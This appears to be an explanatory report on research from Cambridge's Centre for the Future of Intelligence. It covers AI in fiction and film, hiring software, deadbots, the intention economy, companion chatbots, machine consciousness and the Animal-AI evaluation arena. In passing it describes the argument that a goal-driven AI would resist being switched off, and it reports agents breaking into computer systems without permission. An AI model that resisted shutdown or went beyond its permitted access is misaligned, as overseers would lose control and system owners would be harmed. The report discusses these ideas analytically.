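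The wording also matters. "AI might make our day-to-day lives easier" is a much weaker prediction than "we could live forever", so it isn't surprising that more people believed it. The uprising statement was only that computers might become "more powerful than us", so people could agree with it without expecting violence. The paper acknowledges that its descriptions of obsolescence and alienation accidentally overlapped, because both mentioned relationships.

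Almost 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought they were too old, some thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did, and others complained that nobody had asked them. The researchers suggested testing whether stories in which ordinary people take part in decisions about AI would make audiences feel less powerless.

### Who builds AI in films

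*Who makes AI?* (2023), by Cave, Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, examines how films portray the people who create AI. They listed 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes between 1920 and 2020. AI appeared in 142 of them, and 86 of those showed or mentioned at least one person or organisation that made it. McInerney has also studied the racial rhetoric of the AI race.

Of the 116 AI creators in the films, nine (8%) were female. The total includes companies with no named scientist, and the nine include an alien and an emoji. Among humans alone, there were seven women and 88 men, a similar proportion. The first woman did not appear until 1997, in an Austin Powers film. Half of the women were subordinate to a man, and 37 of the 38 characters portrayed as geniuses were male.

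The paper compares this 8% with women's 22% share of the AI workforce and concludes that films are even more male than the industry. But the 22% is a recent figure, while the 8% covers a century of films. For most of that century no film had a female AI creator, so the share in recent films must be higher than 8%. A fair comparison would use only films from the same years as the workforce data.

The report argues that girls who never see a female AI scientist are less likely to become one. The peer-reviewed version of *Who makes AI?* calls the effect of media on careers well established. Its sources include Steinke (2017), *Adolescent Girls’ STEM Identity Formation and Media Images of STEM Professionals*, a review of how the media portray people in science and technology. It also cites a survey in which 63% of women working in those fields called Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*,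 a role model. 21st Century Fox, the company behind the programme, was one of the survey's sponsors. The women may also have liked Scully because they were already interested in science.

Stronger support comes from research on *brilliance bias*, the tendency to associate exceptional intelligence with men. Lin Bian and colleagues found that women lose interest in a field when told that it requires brilliance. Films full of male geniuses might have the same effect, although the film study didn't test this.

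### The Whiteness of AI

*The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020) made the programme's most disputed argument, that AI is usually portrayed as both White (the ethnicity) and white (the colour). The paper covers humanoid robots, voice assistants, stock pictures, and film and television. White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop and the android Ava in *Ex Machina*, and a White actor voices the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

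Machines have no ethnicity, so the argument needs evidence that people see one in them. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues coloured pictures of a robot to match the skin of Black and White people and asked participants what race it was. Between 53% and 70% named the matching race, and only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". In another experiment, people played a game in which they had to shoot armed targets quickly. They showed a bias against Black robots similar to the one players had shown against Black people.

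Cave and Dihal offered three explanations:

1. White designers and film-makers treat their own appearance as the default. Cave and Dihal thought this was insufficient, because the same industries have often given aliens the features of other races. The emperor Ming in *Flash Gordon*, for example, is an East Asian stereotype.
2. Western culture has long associated intelligence, professional work and power with White people, so people who imagine a machine with these qualities imagine a White one. Dihal told the University of Cambridge that White culture can't imagine superior beings who resemble races it has treated as inferior.
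3. A White robot servant allows White people to imagine a life of leisure with no people of colour in it, even as servants.

In "The Whiteness of AI", Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal thought that portraying AI as White could reinforce prejudice, including in hiring, and make people more inclined to trust a machine over a person of colour. They also thought it could focus the debate about jobs on White professionals, although poorer people may lose more.

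Cave and Dihal described their method as interpretive. They chose films as examples, whereas the later film study counted them. Their first image search produced only two pictures of human hands and two of humanoid robots that they could classify. The robots were white plastic, but Bartneck's experiment used human skin tones, so it provides little evidence of how people see white plastic. There is also a simpler explanation for the contrast with aliens. Lazy writers make aliens look foreign because they come from far away, while a robot tends to resemble whoever built it.

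The most hostile response, Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021), rejected Cave and Dihal's argument on the grounds that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic. That may be true, but it does not answer their argument, which was about how people portray AI.

In *More than Skin Deep* (2021), the philosopher Shelley Park accepted much of Cave and Dihal's argument and wanted to extend it. Park pointed out that gender affects how people portray machines, that White machines come in many varieties, and that hiring a more diverse cast wouldn't be enough. Cave and Dihal agreed, but replied that variety among White characters isn't diversity. In their view, a White machine can be a hero, a villain or a friend, while others get a few stereotyped parts.

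*Ex Machina* is a good test of that reply. Its cast is more diverse than the picture of Ava suggests, since Oscar Isaac, a Hispanic actor, plays the inventor and at least three of his androids aren't White. But the film still has a racial hierarchy. Ava, who is White, is articulate and escapes, while the Asian android Kyoko can't speak and the Black android appears without a head.

Cave and Dihal also accepted the philosopher Robert Sparrow's point that making robots Black would recall slavery, because many robots are servants. They suggested avoiding human features, writing stories that criticise the stereotype, or showing powerful and intelligent machines that aren't White.

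### Stories from outside the English-speaking world

The Royal Society report covered only the English-speaking West. CFI followed it with the Global AI Narratives project, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and ended in the book *Imagining AI*. According to the editors' summary in The Living Library, Hollywood dominates how people picture AI well beyond the English-speaking countries, but other cultures have their own traditions of imagining intelligent machines, which differ greatly in religion, philosophy, literature and film.

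The programme's standard example is Japan, where fiction more often presents an intelligent machine as a friend or a tool, like Doraemon the robot cat or Mighty Atom, the boy robot known in English as Astro Boy. Cave and colleagues also report that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend than the British respondents were.

Another Japanese character, Tetsujin-28, is a giant robot with no will of its own. It can't rebel, but its behaviour depends entirely on who holds the remote control, so it raises the fear of misuse, which the four pairs leave out.

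These are a few well-known characters, and Japan also has dark stories, such as *Ghost in the Shell*, in which a rogue program breaks into people's minds. *Imagining AI* is better evidence that other traditions exist than that any nation has a single attitude to machines.

Researchers in Japan have also studied AI in fiction without using CFI's categories. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, a computational analysis of 115 fictional AI systems, found two common stereotypes: an inflexible machine that runs out of control, and a humanlike robot that stands for people from a different culture. Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers destroy their masters, is an example of the second. The second stereotype complicates the Whiteness argument, since a robot with a White actor's face may still represent an oppressed group. Cave and Dihal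 argued that in such cases, including *Blade Runner*, even rebels modelled on slaves look White because White audiences could imagine being overtaken only by superior versions of themselves.

### Do stories change attitudes?

Drage said that "science fiction shapes reality", according to Grahame (2023), in *Where are the women AI specialists*. The evidence supports something weaker.

The best evidence about researchers comes from *What AI researchers read*, for which Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 people working on AI in Britain about the books they read for pleasure. Literature played a part in their choice of career and research subject, their sense of community, how they explained their work, and how they thought about ethics and the future. Twenty people's recollections can show that this happens, but not how often. It is also possible that a teenager who loves machines would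 choose both robot novels and a computing degree without either causing the other.

There is less evidence about how fiction influences the public. Of the 622 people who described AI in the British survey, 14 mentioned fiction, which Cave and colleagues said was too few for any conclusion. People can forget where they got an idea, so the low number doesn't rule out an influence, but another result is some evidence against one. Tabloid newspapers often illustrate articles about AI with the Terminator, and Cave and colleagues expected people in lower-income groups to see more of this. Those people were less likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than us (39% against 47%).

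Experts usually assume that stories about AI strongly influence public perception. Those interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named science fiction as the greatest influence and mentioned *The Terminator* most often. These are informed opinions rather than measurements of the effect.

The online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are more direct evidence, since they show that an account of AI catastrophe can make people more worried about it. But they used short accounts rather than films, and the effect may not last. A better test would randomly assign people to watch *Ex Machina* or an unrelated thriller and ask them a month later what they thought about regulating AI.

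Public attitudes also influence the stories, because studios sell people stories about things they already fear. There is hardly any evidence that public attitudes to AI affect laws and research grants, beyond comparisons with nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

### Where a fear comes from and whether it is justified

Even if British people feared an AI uprising only because of *The Terminator*, the fear could still be correct. Rejecting a belief merely because of how people came to hold it is the *genetic fallacy*. For example, someone who learned from a disaster film that asteroids sometimes hit the Earth is still right about that.

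The popularity of the fear of killer robots is hardly any evidence for it, because screenwriters pick threats that make good plots and would have picked killer robots whether or not such machines were possible. This doesn't affect other arguments for the fear. For example, many AI safety researchers argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

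Cave, Dihal and their co-authors suggested in the Royal Society report that the fear of domination by AI may reflect colonial history, in which one group justified ruling another by claiming to be more intelligent. This could plausibly explain why the fear appeals to Western audiences, but it doesn't make the fear less reasonable. The same history could even support it, since people with better technology did conquer others.

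The CFI authors mostly avoid the fallacy. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal wrote that whether a view of AI counts as extreme depends on one's standpoint, because experts disagree so widely. The Royal Society report lists the benefits of extreme fears, such as early attention to safety. Their position is best read as a claim that stories affect which dangers people notice and what they imagine when they hear about them. One of the experts interviewed about missing narratives similarly described the fear of a robot takeover as inspired by science fiction but "perhaps, to some extent, legitimate".

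However, the 2018 report also warned about "false fears" and contrasted stories with "the reality of the technology", which required taking a side on what AI would become. It said many of the stories concerned things decades if not centuries away. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had better grounds in 2025 for calling the race to artificial general intelligence a dangerous fiction. He and Kristy Loke examined what the Chinese government was doing, rather than dismissing the story because companies profited from it.

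The report's criticism of robot bodies has held up much better since 2018 than its timescale. AI laboratories have now reported agents that broke into computer systems without permission, a kind of disobedience that many people had thought of as science fiction. Because these agents were software, pictures of metal soldiers would not have helped anyone expect them.

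## Research on harms from AI systems in use today

Most of the AI that affects people's lives today is ordinary commercial software, such as tools for scoring job applicants, recommending purchases or providing companionship to lonely people. CFI researchers have studied several of these products, usually by analysing companies' claims about them or imagining what could go wrong, and only occasionally through tests.

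### Hiring software that promises to remove bias

Employers with thousands of applicants can have software assess recorded video interviews. Some vendors claim that this is fairer, as well as faster, than using human interviewers. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth, who now publishes as Kerry McInerney, disputed the claim of fairness. Both also worked on the study of AI creators in films.

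Drage and Mackereth focused on three companies. Retorio and myInterview used video to score candidates on the "Big Five" personality traits: extroversion, agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. HireVue, the oldest company in the market, had stopped analysing video after an external audit, but still analysed the keywords in candidates' answers. They searched the companies' white papers and nearly 1,300 web pages for "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender", and studied how the companies used them.

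Retorio called its models "blind to age, gender, or skin color". It said it compared the average personality scores of different groups and would adjust them if it found a significant gap. According to myInterview, judging candidates by what they said rather than how they looked would encourage diversity. Drage and Mackereth had four objections:

1. Race and gender aren't labels that a programmer can delete. They affect how people learn to speak, which jobs they have had and how others interpret their faces. Software that doesn't know a candidate's sex still receives a lot of information that her sex has influenced.
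2. Buying software lets a company avoid examining itself. If women leave because of harassment or low pay, a fairer shortlist won't keep them.
3. Software doesn't simply find a personality in a face, because people first decided which expressions count as signs of which trait. In the early twentieth century Katherine Blackford recommended a similar method of judging job candidates by their faces, and it drew on racist pseudoscience.
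4. The software helps to create the "ideal candidate" it claims to find. Vendors set it up to look for traits the employer already likes, and candidates learn to imitate them. Some universities now coach students for AI interviews.

The second objection applies to almost any new hiring method and isn't much of a reason to reject one that works. The first and fourth are stronger because an outsider could check their prediction that the software will favour people who resemble the existing staff. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool in 2018 because the tool had marked women down based on clues to gender in their CVs.

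Retorio's check on average scores doesn't resolve these objections, because software that gave every candidate a random score would be useless but would also produce equal averages for men and women.

Drage and Mackereth didn't test whether the products discriminate, and they accepted that such tools might help some employers to recruit a more diverse staff. Vallance's BBC article, *AI tools fail to reduce recruitment bias*, reported the study as finding that the tools do not reduce bias or improve diversity, which an analysis of marketing can't establish. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* describes two field experiments in which using AI to recruit for technology jobs in some cases more than doubled women's share of the top applicants. The experiments show that AI can sometimes improve on biased human judgement, though not that software can read personality from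 a face.

### The Personality Machine

Six Cambridge computer science students worked with Drage and Mackereth on a demonstration separate from the journal article. Their program rates a photograph of a face on the Big Five personality traits. Users can then put on glasses, adjust the lighting or apply a filter and see the scores change, according to the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine by Group Lima*. Euan Ong, one of the students, said in the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue* that models like this learn from pictures of people and often connect personality with irrelevant features such as brightness.

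A program that rates a man as conscientious in a bright room and careless in a dim one isn't measuring his conscientiousness. However, Ong called the program a "toy version" of the models the students believed companies used. It shows that the method can fail badly, but not how often commercial products fail.

In 2021 the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk had actors test Retorio's software. Glasses lowered one candidate's score for conscientiousness, and a bookshelf in the background raised another's considerably. A headscarf lowered a candidate's score for neuroticism, presumably a favorable change to employers. Reporters from *MIT Technology Review* found that myInterview's assessment changed with the language a candidate spoke. Drage and Mackereth acknowledged that the Retorio test didn't prove racial bias. But an unreliable score can still systematically disadvantage some candidates,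 since someone who lives in one crowded room is less likely to have a bookshelf behind her.

The only reply in Vallance's report came from the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, a British professional body. Its representative, Hayfa Mohdzaini, said AI could increase diversity by filtering a larger pool of candidates, but could also miss good ones if its rules or data were poor. Only 8% of employers used AI to select candidates, according to the institute's research. Drage and Mackereth had cited a broader measure, from a survey of 500 mid-sized organisations in five countries, in which 24% already used AI for some part of recruitment.

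The law has changed since 2022, but mostly in ways legislators had already planned. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes hiring software as high-risk, as the 2021 draft did. Companies don't have to meet the main high-risk requirements until December 2027, because of a delay that *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned most uses of AI to infer emotions at work, although a vendor might argue that personality isn't an emotion.

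New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The auditors compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so a tool that chose at random would probably pass. Britain's data protection regulator investigated recruitment software, and an audit found several fairness problems, according to CREST's *AI in Recruitment*. The American government withdrew its guidance on AI and employment discrimination in January 2025, though the underlying laws still apply, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*.

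### A project on what European law should mean

The European Commission wanted its AI Act to make AI "trustworthy" and "human-centric", but it is hard to say what those words require. A hiring tool could serve the employer well and the applicants badly, and "human-centric" does not specify whose interests should come first.

*Desirable Digitalisation: Rethinking AI for Just and Sustainable Futures*, a joint programme of the universities of Cambridge and Bonn, studies questions like this. Stephen Cave leads it with the Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel, according to the Centre's *Desirable Digitalisation*, and Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, funds it. The five-year programme began with a meeting in Bonn on 23 September 2022. Its researchers study how new technology and its regulation affect social justice and the environment, and how to assess an AI system's effect on people's basic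 rights, according to the same source.

The programme is a framework for many studies, so there isn't a single finding to judge. It started more than a year after the Commission published its draft of the AI Act, and the final Act gave it less opportunity for influence than its founders might have hoped. The Act requires mainly public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance, to assess effects on fundamental rights. A private employer that screens applicants with AI usually doesn't have to. Organisations that must make an assessment still have to work out what a meaningful one would look like.

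### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Stiftung Mercator also helped to fund CFI's best-known work on *deadbots*, which hardly any laws mention. A deadbot is a chatbot that imitates a dead person, using material such as their messages and voice recordings. In 2021 newspapers reported that a man had used a website called Project December to talk to a simulation of his dead fiancée. OpenAI then reportedly cut off the site's access to its model because the site had broken safety rules. Project December continued with its own technology.

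Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, thought earlier writers had paid too little attention to how many people a deadbot affects. They distinguished the *data donor*, whom the bot imitates, from the *data recipient*, who holds the donor's messages, and the *service interactant*, who is meant to talk to the bot. One person can be both recipient and interactant. They then described three fictional products and a fictional family for each.

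| Invented product | What happens | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|
| **MaNana** | Bianca uploads messages from her grandmother, Laura, who died seven years ago. When the free trial ends, the bot interrupts her cooking to recommend a delivery service. She can delete her account but not the bot. | Ask relatives what the dead person would have wanted; retire bots respectfully |
| **Paren't** | A dying mother trains a bot to comfort her eight-year-old son. It tells him she will always be there for him, then starts to describe meeting him in person. | Adults only; clear warnings about risks and about what the bot is |
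| **Stay** | A dying father secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription. His son ignores the bot and gets a stream of messages. His daughter finds it exhausting, but the company won't switch it off. | Consent from both donor and interactant; an easy way to stop |

Their *principle of mutual consent* is most useful in the third case. The father agreed to the bot but his children never did, so under this principle the company would have had to ask them first. The children could also have opted out later. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska wanted companies to retire bots that nobody uses, so the father's would eventually have disappeared.

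The principle does much less for Laura, who died before such services were well known. The researchers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi had proposed banning people from recreating relatives and friends who hadn't consented. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska rejected a ban because companies would struggle to check whether the dead had agreed. They proposed instead that companies ask users questions such as whether they ever discussed how the person wanted to be remembered. Bianca could answer in good faith and still recreate Laura. The paper's proposals therefore protect the living better than the dead, although the paper starts from the dignity of both.

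Nora Freya Lindemann had suggested regulating deadbots as medical devices. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska thought this too restrictive, and also too narrow because it covers only bots meant to help with grief. Bianca, for instance, was no longer grieving and just missed her grandmother. The two were stricter about children. They wanted age limits until companies could show that the products were at least harmless, because researchers know very little about how deadbots affect children. Unlike the videos and letters that children already keep from the dead, a deadbot can reply to them and promise to visit.

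Their method is *design fiction*. The scenarios show that a harm is possible and help designers prevent it, but they do not show how common it is or whether most users would welcome the service. The paper includes no interviews with people who have used a deadbot. In *Generative Ghosts* (2024), other researchers looked at benefits as well as risks and called for studies that would help people who want an AI afterlife to have one safely.

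The law has changed little. EU data protection rules don't cover dead people, though member states can make their own. In November 2025 Hollanek still described the industry as largely unregulated, according to Polskie Radio (2025). The only comparable policy Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska had found was OpenAI's rule about simulating real people, which was older than the paper and bound only OpenAI's customers.

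### A market in intentions

MaNana's advertisement annoyed Bianca because it came from her grandmother, but it was also well timed, since the bot had information about what she was about to eat. Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at CFI, and Jonnie Penn, a historian of technology there, think companies could build a large business on such information. Their paper *Beware the Intention Economy* came out in the *Harvard Data Science Review* on 30 December 2024. Fast Company Middle East quotes their definition of the intention economy as "a digital marketplace for commodified signals of 'intent'".

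Social media companies sell attention, by charging advertisers to appear in front of people. According to the University of Cambridge, Chaudhary and Penn see the intention economy as attention "plotted in time". It might work like this:

1. A woman tells her AI assistant that she may visit her sister at Easter.
2. The system works out what she wants and links it to her politics, her way of speaking and choices she has made before.
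3. It predicts what she will do, such as whether she will pay more to avoid changing trains.
4. The company sells that prediction, or the chance to influence her, to a travel firm.
5. The assistant brings up the firm's offer in words that suit her, perhaps weeks before she would have searched for a ticket.

Search engines already sell something close to step 1, since a person who types "train to Leeds" has revealed an intention and advertisers bid to respond to it. With conversational AI, the company would learn of the plan earlier and could try to persuade the person to change it. Chaudhary and Penn were worried about elections and the press as well as shopping. The same five steps would work on a voter who mentions that she is undecided.

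They based these conclusions on a close reading of technical and critical literature, including unpublished papers, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *LLMs, Chatbots*. They ran no experiment, and some of the signs they cite are ambiguous. One is a 2023 appeal in which OpenAI asked for data that "expresses human intention", according to Inquirer's *AI-driven ‘intention economy’ might manipulate user decisions*. A company would also need such data to build an assistant that understands requests. Another is CICERO, a Meta system that plays the board game Diplomacy by predicting what other players intend and persuading them to cooperate, according to SciTechDaily. CICERO shows that a machine can combine the two skills in a game, but it is little evidence that anyone is selling the results. Penn said that these developments weren't necessarily bad.

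Most published responses have been sympathetic. *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects*, an essay from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, extends the idea to a "curiosity graph", a record of how a person's questions develop that companies might eventually trade.

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see. This goes some way towards the predicted open market in people's plans, though it isn't one yet. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative AI that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but the ban probably doesn't cover an assistant that nudges a user towards a more expensive train ticket.

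### AI companions

*All too human?* (2024), by AI:FAR co-director Henry Shevlin, surveys the risks and benefits of *social AI*, which it defines as conversational systems that cater to needs such as romance, companionship or entertainment. The paper is a philosophical overview and does not include a study of users.

His later work puts more of the responsibility on designers. *Anthropomorphism* is the tendency to see human qualities in something that isn't human, as when a driver pleads with a car. Shevlin and the roboticist Minja Axelsson distinguish this from *anthropomimesis*, in which developers deliberately build in human-like features. If a chatbot has a name and a flirtatious voice, its maker can hardly blame users for treating it as a person. Shevlin calls the industry's recent enthusiasm for such features the "anthropomimetic turn".

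Direct evidence of harm is still limited. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge cites a study by MIT and OpenAI of more than 40 million ChatGPT interactions, which found that heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness and less social contact. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, and ChatGPT isn't mainly a companion chatbot. The most serious cases are individual ones, such as that of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming intensely attached to a chatbot. His mother sued its maker, Character.AI.

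Character.AI has since limited under-18s to two hours a day, banned open-ended chats for them and begun to phase out their access, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). UT Austin reports that New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and that the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least in some circumstances, to tell people they are talking to a machine. British law covers these chatbots only partly. The Bennett School notes that the Online Safety Act applies when they let users share content, which leaves out much of what happens in private conversations.

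The American laws resemble what CFI's researchers recommended, particularly on telling users what they are talking to. But the deaths and lawsuits explain when the laws were passed much better than any philosophy paper. Such warnings may also achieve little. According to PRISM's *The Illusion of Consciousness in AI Companionship*, people can become attached to a companion they know is software, just as they cry at films about characters they know are invented.

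### Is anybody there?

Some users believe that their companion chatbot has feelings. In *Consciousness, machines, and moral status* (2024), Shevlin doubted that science can currently tell them whether they are right, because researchers have no agreed test to apply to machines. He argued that changes in public attitudes, driven by closer relationships with chatbots, will probably settle the question if anything does.

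This prediction about society could be wrong. If it is right, companies have a lot of influence over a moral question in which they have a financial interest. A firm can make its chatbot sound hurt when a customer cancels, or train it to deny having feelings, and either choice will affect what the public believes.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has described current AI as "internally blank" although it simulates all the characteristics of consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, so running the right program on a computer wouldn't be enough to produce it.

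Shevlin has written a reply to Seth, "Aeroplanes also fly", which Shevlin (2026) lists as forthcoming in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Its subtitle refers to *analytic functionalism*, the view that what we mean by a mental state is the role it plays. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries typically cause and that makes us wince and avoid the injury next time. On this view, anything with a state that played this whole role would be in pain, whatever it was made of. Similarly, aeroplanes have no feathers and don't flap their wings, but nobody says they only simulate flying.

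The analogy works if consciousness, like flight, is a matter of what something does. Seth's supporters can instead compare consciousness to a storm, since a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet. No behavioural test can decide between the two analogies, because both sides expect a good enough simulation to behave exactly like a conscious being.

Shevlin has also discussed objections to *sentientism*, the view that a being matters morally only if it can feel, according to PRISM's *Henry Shevlin*. If sentientism is wrong, a machine might deserve some moral consideration even if Suleyman is right about it. That would strengthen the case for chatbot rights, a subject over which Shevlin expects culture wars.

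Companies have started to take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously. Shevlin spoke at 2025 workshops on AI consciousness and welfare held by Google and by Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the subject (Shevlin 2026). In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have passed laws to stop AI from gaining legal personhood.

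### Who pays for AI elsewhere

Rachel Adams, now CFI's executive director, is more concerned with people who are harmed by AI and may get little from it than with those who use the products that may harm them, such as job applicants, mourners and lonely teenagers. In *The New Empire of AI* (2024), she argues that growing inequality is the biggest threat to the good that AI could do. She wrote the book while running the Global Centre on AI Governance and was a research associate at CFI, so it is only partly CFI's work.

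She uses the word "empire" for a relationship in which rich countries own the companies and data centres, while poorer ones supply minerals and labour and buy the finished product. Talk of "the cloud" hides this by making AI sound weightless. At the book's launch, speakers discussed the energy, water, rare earths and undersea cables that AI depends on, according to the University of Cape Town's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025). They also criticised AI as a political project that reduces a good life to productivity and efficiency.

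Adams predicts that rich countries will feel the effects too. As opportunities concentrate in a few places, more people will migrate there, according to Tattered Cover's page for *The New Empire of AI*. Her book as a whole is a political argument and does not measure how much inequality AI has caused.

An optimist could argue that AI may help the poor most, because a village clinic that will never employ a cardiologist could consult a chatbot. Adams thinks AI could build a better world, but only if its production and use spread beyond wealthy nations, according to Tantor's *The New Empire of AI*. Use is easier to spread than production. A university in Nairobi can adapt an existing model to Swahili for far less than it would cost to train a leading one, but the university would still depend on a foreign developer, which could raise its prices or withdraw the next version.

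Before the book came out, Adams was one of the lead drafters of the African Union's continental AI strategy, according to the World Economic Forum's *Rachel Adams*. African governments endorsed the strategy in July 2024, but it is not binding and can't by itself provide the chips and electricity the continent lacks.

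## Measuring what AI systems can do

A minister who worries that an AI system is dangerous, or an employer who hopes it is useful, first has to find out what it can do. Most people look at its benchmark scores, which are the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that it gets right. Members of CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme think these scores reveal less than they seem to, because they show how often a system succeeds but not which ability it has.

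*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that scored 79.8% on an American mathematics competition. That score can't predict which of two questions from the competition, one easy and one hard, the model will get right. The same model would also score lower on a harder competition.

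José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia who also has a post at CFI, separates performance from ability. A system's performance depends partly on the test, while its abilities stay the same when the test changes. *Capability evaluation* is testing meant to reveal these abilities and so predict success on new tasks.

Psychologists who study animals have worked on this problem for about a century, since they can't ask a rat how it found the food. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes three principles behind a good animal experiment. Apart from the ability under study, the task should require only abilities and motivations the animal already has, such as walking and wanting food. The animal shouldn't be able to succeed without the ability under study. The experimenter should remove other clues, such as smells in a maze.

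An experimenter can put food at the end of each arm of an eight-armed maze and use the amount a rat collects as a crude score. If the rat also avoids the arms it has already emptied, that is evidence that it remembers where it has been. In IEEE Spectrum's *Animal-AI Olympics Tests AI on Intelligence Tasks for Crows and Chimps*, Matthew Crosby, an AI researcher at CFI's Imperial College spoke, described the distinction as one between understanding and rote memorisation.

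### The Animal-AI Olympics

In 2019 Crosby and his colleagues turned this idea into a competition for AI systems. Its six team members came from Cambridge, Imperial and Valencia, and all gave CFI as an affiliation, so the competition was more clearly CFI's own work than most of the AI:FAR reports. Crosby, Beyret and Halina wrote in their announcement that AI had made great progress on the hard problems and that it was "now time to tackle the easy ones".

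The competition took place in a simulated arena with a tiled floor, a fence and realistic physics. The AI system, or *agent*, controlled a ball that could roll forwards or backwards and turn on the spot, and it saw the arena through a single camera. Green and gold balls stood for food. The arena could also contain red balls and coloured zones that reduced the agent's score, as well as ramps, tunnels, transparent walls and movable boxes. The score also fell slightly with every moment, which rewarded speed.

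One of the ten categories was about *object permanence*, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. A test from a later version of the arena, described by Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in their own paper called *The Animal-AI Environment*, goes like this:

1. The agent starts at one side of the arena, unable to move, and sees a green ball.
2. The ball drops behind a blue wall. The agent can no longer see any food.
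3. The agent can now move.
4. It gets the food if it goes round the wall before time runs out.

An agent that has only learned to roll towards green things has nothing to roll towards at step 3. One that wanders at random may find the food by luck. A single success therefore doesn't prove much, so researchers need many versions of the test, with the food disappearing in different places. Psychologists have given similar tests to babies, apes and parrots.

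The competition had 300 tests. Nematode worms could pass the easiest, and only animals such as crows and chimpanzees had solved the hardest. Entrants could train their agents however they liked, but the organisers kept the tests secret. If agents could have practised them, their scores would have been another measure of memorisation.

Beyret and colleagues showed how strongly practice on similar tasks can distort a result. They trained one agent to find food in small square mazes on a 2×2 grid, and another in arenas with a growing number of randomly placed walls. They then tested both agents on four kinds of maze.

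| Agent's training | 2×2 maze | 3×3 maze | Scrambled maze | Circular maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 mazes | 99% | 78% | 55% | 41% |
| Random walls | 64% | 70% | 53% | 39% |

The first agent's 99% success rate mostly measured how well it had learned one type of maze, rather than its skill at mazes in general. In a circular maze, its success rate fell by more than half, and it did hardly better than an agent that had never seen a maze.

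### Agents against children

GoodAI, one of the sponsors, reports in *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020) that the competition attracted more than 60 entries. Halfway through, the best agents were passing about 40% of the tests, while people passed nearly all. Agents did best at navigating and choosing between rewards, and worst when they had to plan or keep track of things they couldn't see.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* then compared the top agents with children aged 6 to 10. The journal version of *The Animal-AI Environment* reports that the 59 children did significantly better than even the best agents. Another group, which later built its own version of the arena, summarised the results by category in *Articulated Animal AI* (2024). The table combines that summary with the descriptions of the tests.

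| Category | What the agent has to do | Best agents compared with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Fetch food with nothing else in the arena | Not significantly worse |
| Preferences | Choose the better reward | Significantly worse |
| Obstacles | Explore around objects that are in the way | Significantly worse |
| Avoidance | Keep away from harmful things | Significantly worse |
| Spatial reasoning | Use simple physics and remember places | Significantly worse |
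| Robustness | Solve a familiar problem that looks different | Significantly worse |
| Internal models | Find its way when the lights go out | Not significantly worse |
| Object permanence | Look for food that is out of sight | Significantly worse |
| Numerosity | Compare sets of rewards | Not significantly worse |
| Causal reasoning | Plan ahead | Significantly worse |

A profile like this is more useful than the overall score, since it suggests that a designer should work on object permanence before food retrieval. But the children took only a subset of the tests, so the comparison may have missed some differences in the other three categories. Most of the tests in the dark were also simple, and an agent may have passed some by continuing in the same direction.

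The comparison was fair in that neither side had practised the tests, but the children had an advantage. A six-year-old has spent years in a world where things fall and roll behind furniture, while the agents had only the training their designers gave them. The comparison measured what the agents of 2019 had learned, so it isn't evidence that AI can't learn these skills.

The arena has stayed in use since the competition ended. Its main set now has 900 tests, and there are thousands more on object permanence alone. Players can appear as a hedgehog, a panda or a pig, which makes it more appealing to children. Researchers have also used it to test language models that can process images.

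### Knowing when a system will fail

By 2023, language models had become the main subject of AI evaluation, and most of their tests were exam questions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), co-written by John Burden and Lucy Cheke of CFI, argued that when the stakes are high, knowing when a system will succeed matters more than raising its average score in unpredictable ways. For example, a doctor can more safely use a tool that reliably fails on children's X-rays and reliably succeeds on adults' than one that is right slightly more often but fails without any pattern.

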